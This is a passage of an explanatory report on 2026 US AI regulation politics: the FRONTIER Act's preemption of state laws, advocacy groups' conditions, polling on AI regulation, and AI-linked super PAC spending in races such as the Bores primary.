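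In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson credited the sponsors with fixing some problems but objected that preemption would start immediately, while the inspection market would take years to develop. He noted that preemption no longer had an expiry date. The group also complained that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's whistleblower protections might survive, because Section 9 does not mention whistleblowing.

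### How strong is strong enough?

The network has not published a test for "stronger safeguards". ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets out a test with six conditions, which are the closest thing to a definition from an organization that Carson leads.

| ARI's condition | The FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|
| Developers do not set the standards alone | Partly met: Commerce sets minimum requirements for frameworks, but developers choose their own risk thresholds |
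| Government standards are mandatory and enforceable | Largely met, with daily fines |
| Models pass a substantive evaluation before release | Partly met: developers publish risk assessments, but there is no test a model must pass |
| A clear procedure exists for halting dangerous models | Met, with hearings and court review |
| Independent checks, supplied by government at first | Partly met: private inspectors from the start |
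| Narrow preemption, only once the other conditions hold | Narrow, but immediate and with no end date |

Other safety advocates judged the same bill quite differently. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the June draft was the best federal framework yet but harmful on balance because of its preemption. He called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, also quoted there, praised the bill but still wanted state laws to remain until their replacements were ready. These advocates mostly share Carson's aims but disagree about how much preemption to accept in return for federal safeguards.

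ARI's conditions for accepting preemption have varied. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a floor that states could exceed, and called these the minimum they would expect. Those terms rule out the narrow preemption that ARI's six conditions allow. Public Knowledge, a consumer technology group, signed the letter although it also backed the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases, a feed of congressional press releases.

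The letter arrived as senators were negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If the bill kept states from adding requirements, it would be a ceiling, but probably a higher one than SB 53 or the RAISE Act. "Stronger" is therefore ambiguous, because a federal law can require more than California does today and still be weaker than what California would have enacted in 2029.

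On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced a separate plan the same day. If the eventual bills let states keep stronger laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act will stand wherever they are stricter, and most of Carson's objections will no longer apply. It is not possible to tell from an outline whether the bills will do this. Even under the July text, a state could argue that a law already in force imposes no "new" obligations, although the sponsors plainly meant to reach such laws. The network does not appear to have taken a public position on either November proposal.

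### Congress in December 2026

No federal statute overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control the House and the Senate, and they plan many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

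Passing them into law is harder, because Trump can veto any bill and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, treats the veto as a reason for Congress to settle on light-touch rules.

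Preemption is the obvious thing for Democrats to offer in return for the president's signature, because his administration has wanted it since at least 2025. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, told CNBC that there is "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing", which leaves room for a deal that pairs preemption with something else. Carson's allies would then have to say what they would accept. They can wait on preemption, since without a deal SB 53 stays in force and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, but waiting would not bring them the federal safeguards they also want.

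## Polls and the appeal to Democratic voters

The network's case to Democratic politicians is that most voters want AI regulated, that a Democrat therefore loses nothing by calling for regulation, and that the network will pay for a defense if the industry attacks. Carson relied on polling from the start, citing "overwhelming voter support for guardrails" in the press release that announced the network, according to Urwin in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. The promise of defense shows mainly in the network's spending. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war in a Manhattan congressional race*, that politicians who lead the push for regulation can count on Public First Action's support.

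### What the pollsters asked

When Anthropic announced its first gift, it cited a recent poll in which 69 percent of respondents said the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI". The number and the phrase match Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a telephone survey from ten months earlier. Quinnipiac, which has no stake in AI policy, repeated the question in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

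The polls on state AI laws came from groups fighting preemption at the time. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, worked with the firm Echelon Insights on *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025) while the ten-year moratorium was before the Senate. Demand Progress, a progressive nonprofit, used Tavern Research for its *Poll* (2025) during the Republicans' second attempt at preemption that November. The Center Square, a news service, asked a question much like Quinnipiac's but offered more answer choices.

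| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | April 3–7, 2025 | 1,562 adults | Is the government "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not"? | No 69%, yes 15% |
| Common Sense Media | Released May 29, 2025 | 1,022 voters | Should the budget bill stop states from regulating AI for ten years? | 59% opposed |
| Demand Progress | November 24–25, 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | Should Democratic leaders oppose or support a bill preempting state AI laws? | Democrats: oppose 70%, support 15%. Independents: oppose 79%, support 4% |
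| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 adults | Same as April 2025 | No 74%, yes 13% |
| The Center Square | June 1–4 | 2,585 respondents | Is there too little, too much or about the right amount of AI regulation? | Too little 45%, about right 23%, too much 13% |

For a Democrat facing a primary, the claim about public opinion is solid. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 88 percent of Democrats said the government was not doing enough, as did 59 percent of Republicans. (The overall rise from 69 to 74 percent is only a little larger than the sampling error.)

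Whether polls show that "most voters" want more regulation depends partly on the answers offered. Quinnipiac offered two answers, while The Center Square also let people say that the amount of regulation was about right, and the share choosing "too little" fell below half. Differences in sampling may explain some of the gap, but even in The Center Square's poll, people who wanted more regulation outnumbered those who wanted less by more than three to one.

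The polls on state laws are more sensitive to wording. In the Common Sense Media survey, 59 percent opposed the moratorium when asked about it as a provision of the budget bill. But 81 percent agreed with a statement that ended "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", which comes close to an argument against the moratorium.

Opposing a ban on state laws also does not necessarily mean preferring state regulators. When Fox News had voters choose who should oversee AI, 28 percent picked the tech industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. Common Sense Media found that 73 percent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, an option Fox did not offer. Neither advocacy poll reported how voters would react to an exchange like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

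The network does not appear to have published its own issue poll. NOTUS's *Progressives Bet AI Anxiety Will Win Them Elections* cites a poll by "Politico and Public First", but this Public First is a London firm unrelated to the network of the same name.

### What an issue poll cannot show

Issue polls measure what people think of a policy but don't always measure how much they care about it. According to Rogelberg, a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI had gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. Voters who want AI regulated but worry most about rent will probably choose candidates based on housing costs.

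Demand Progress tried to measure the effect on votes directly. Sixty-one percent of Democratic voters said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who backed preemption, and 15 percent said they would be more likely to. People give such answers easily when a pollster has just raised the subject, and a Democrat who is "less likely" to support the incumbent may still prefer that incumbent to any Republican in November.

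These results also don't show whether support would survive an opponent's advertising. A pollster could test this by reading people the best argument for each side, such as the risk of an AI disaster and the risk of falling behind China, and then asking again. Common Sense Media did offer respondents a choice of approaches, and 86 percent preferred protecting children from online dangers to generally avoiding regulation for the sake of growth. But few people would choose the other answer, and a real opponent would not frame the choice that way.

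The network's biggest problem is that "regulating AI" covers much more than its own priorities. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 65 percent opposed an AI data center in their community. A survey of 2,511 working-class voters for the advocacy group Working Families Power, reported by The New Republic, found that at least 80 percent wanted government support for retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI, and 60 percent wanted a pause in building data centers. None of these concerns is among the network's four priorities. The nearest match is Quinnipiac's finding that 76 percent think businesses are not transparent enough about their use of AI, but that finding concerns businesses that use AI, not frontier developers specifically.

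### Did Democrats lose anything by saying so?

The 2026 campaigns are a better test of this appeal than any survey. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with paid ads about holding tech companies accountable, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep running these ads, but it makes a fair point that campaigns test messages before spending heavily on them, so the ads they choose are evidence of what those tests found.

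Democrats then won both chambers and flipped more than two dozen House seats, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for the AI industry* (2026). Attacking the industry evidently did not ruin their chances, but it is much harder to say whether it helped, because the president's party lost almost everywhere that year. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published had records favorable to AI, but that means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records.

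The ads also focused mostly on topics other than the safety of frontier models. According to Tech Oversight, the most common theme linked tech companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. These elections therefore support the general claim that Democrats can safely criticize the AI industry, but they are weaker evidence about how a candidate who campaigns on incident reporting would do.

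### The Bores primary

New York's 12th District, in the middle of Manhattan, is so Democratic that the primary effectively picks its representative. Bores entered the race in October 2025. Leading the Future's affiliates attacked him, first by arguing that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. They also criticized him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Bores says he quit because of that work, and one of Palantir's founders had supported Leading the Future, according to NBC News. The Jobs and Democracy PAC responded with an ad that began "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat".

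By early March the network had spent $602,208 supporting Bores, and Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million opposing him. Each side then gave a poll to Transformer, which published *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

| Candidate | Network's poll | Leading the Future's poll | Result on June 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% | Second |
| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% | Won with 39% |
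| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | Third |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% | Lower |

Carson told Transformer that the attacks had left Bores "leading the primary". A one-point lead does not support that claim. If the pollster interviewed 500 people, a typical sample for a congressional district, the sampling error on a 20 percent share would be about 3.5 points in either direction.

The nine-point gap between the two figures for Bores is too large to be due to chance if both samples were about that size. The pollsters may have differed over who was likely to vote, or asked different questions first. Neither side appears to have published its sample or wording, and both had a reason to release only favorable results. A third poll, for Conway's campaign, also had Bores at 11 percent, which is some reason to think the network's number was too high.

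The June result was closer to the network's poll, which had Bores and Lasher in the top two places, than to Leading the Future's, which had Lasher fourth. But this does not prove that the network's poll was accurate in March. The four candidates accounted for only 70 percent of respondents in the network's poll and 53 percent in Leading the Future's, so many voters had yet to choose one of them. The PAC also spent about $14.4 million of its eventual $15.03 million after that point. Leading the Future's spending against Bores reached $8.1 million, according to Stan, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher. Prediction markets, which already had Lasher well ahead in March, predicted the result better than any of the three polls.

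Voters did not reject safeguards by choosing Lasher. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported. A New Yorker who cared only about AI safety could reasonably have voted for either of the top two candidates, so a Bores victory would not have shown that voters demanded safeguards.

The defeat is more awkward for the network's promise to defend its friends. Bores, a champion of AI regulation, lost even though the network outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin credits the backlash against the attacks. If he is right, Leading the Future's money won Bores some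 of the support that the PAC was paying to win, and nobody can tell how much the PAC's own ads added.

A legislator considering an AI bill could take some comfort from this, because $8.1 million of attacks did not defeat Bores. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, told NOTUS that AI money worried many progressive members who might otherwise push for regulation. But the PAC put most of its campaign money into one candidate, so it could not repeat the effort for many others. Attacks may help it raise more. Public First Action said it took in $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of the primary, and its organizers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's spending, Axios reported.

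### The PAC's other races

The PAC's second-largest investment was $1.62 million for Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who won her primary. It also spent $599,445 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, according to Transformer. Evans lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel in November. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) listed the race among the few competitive ones in which the industries' money had backed the winning side. Evans's loss is weak evidence that the PAC's ads made the difference, because Republicans lost so many seats that night.

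Smaller sums supported Brian Poindexter in Ohio ($570,204), Colin Allred in Texas ($399,676) and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania ($263,250). Brooks was seeking Ryan Mackenzie's seat. Newsweek lists Mackenzie among the defeated incumbents but doesn't name the winner. Neither Newsweek nor White gives a result for Poindexter or Allred.

The PAC spent nothing on Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53. It spent its entire $18.49 million on the five races above and Bores's, so if the network supported Wiener's campaign for Congress, it did so through a different committee.

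### Ads that leave out AI

*AI Is the New AIPAC* (Andrabi, 2026) reports that none of the PAC's ads for Foushee mentioned AI and that they presented her as a fighter against Trump and ICE. In Texas, The Texas Tribune (2026) named the Jobs and Democracy PAC among AI-linked groups with generic names whose ads did not mention AI.

If AI ranks 29th among voters' concerns, an ad about Trump will probably win more Democratic votes than one about safety frameworks. But relying on such ads is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI regulation is popular. Voters who see them do not learn what the sponsor wants on AI, and a candidate who wins with the ads' help has not shown that safeguards attract votes.

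Carson's closest reply is that the subjects are connected. According to Political Bytes (2026), a news digest, he said voters worry about whether the economy works for regular people or just for tech billionaires, and the network argues that the cost of living is inseparable from technology policy. That argument could justify an ad about prices or billionaires, but applying it to an ad about ICE is a stretch.

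### The progressive objection

Andrabi is the communications director of Justice Democrats, a group that backs left-wing challengers. It supported Nida Allam, the county commissioner who ran against Foushee. Allam favored a federal ban on new AI data centers, while Foushee, who sat on the House Democrats' AI commission, opposed one. In Andrabi's view, the industry funded a politician who was supposed to be writing its rules and helped defeat one who had promised to challenge it. Most of the money arrived in the last week of the campaign.

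The basic facts are correct, though the PAC reported spending to support Foushee, not to oppose Allam. In a close primary, the two have much the same effect. Andrabi also accuses AI companies as a group of opposing Junaid Ahmed, a progressive in Illinois, but the PAC reported no spending there. The charge that this PAC works against the industry's critics therefore rests mainly on the Foushee-Allam race.

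The seriousness of the charge depends on what counts as taking on the industry. Stopping data centers would hurt AI companies more than any disclosure law, and the idea is popular with Democrats, 78 percent of whom told Quinnipiac they would oppose a data center in their community. The network has never asked for a ban, and Anthropic, its best-known donor, needs data centers to train its models. The PAC may have seen Foushee as the better ally on transparency, or it may have been protecting a donor's interests. The spending records fit either explanation, and the network does not appear to have explained its choice.

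Andrabi also complains that corporate money discredits the message, whichever company it comes from. He calls the Jobs and Democracy PAC "Anthropic's super PAC". Anthropic answers that its donations cannot be used to influence elections, but this does not address the gifts from its employees or the undisclosed donors behind most of the PAC's money. Lasher made a similar complaint in his victory speech, telling the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

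Other progressives are more forgiving. Demand Progress set up a project to track AI money in elections and chose to follow only Leading the Future. Cooper explained in The American Prospect that the group has limited resources and that Anthropic seems "at least somewhat less evil".

Democrats have another reason for caution, which Andrabi does not raise. The network also supports Republicans, sometimes in races that Democrats need to win. In Alabama it spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary, according to White. Marques then lost to Shomari Figures, a sitting Democratic congressman, in a district that Republicans had redrawn in their own favor.
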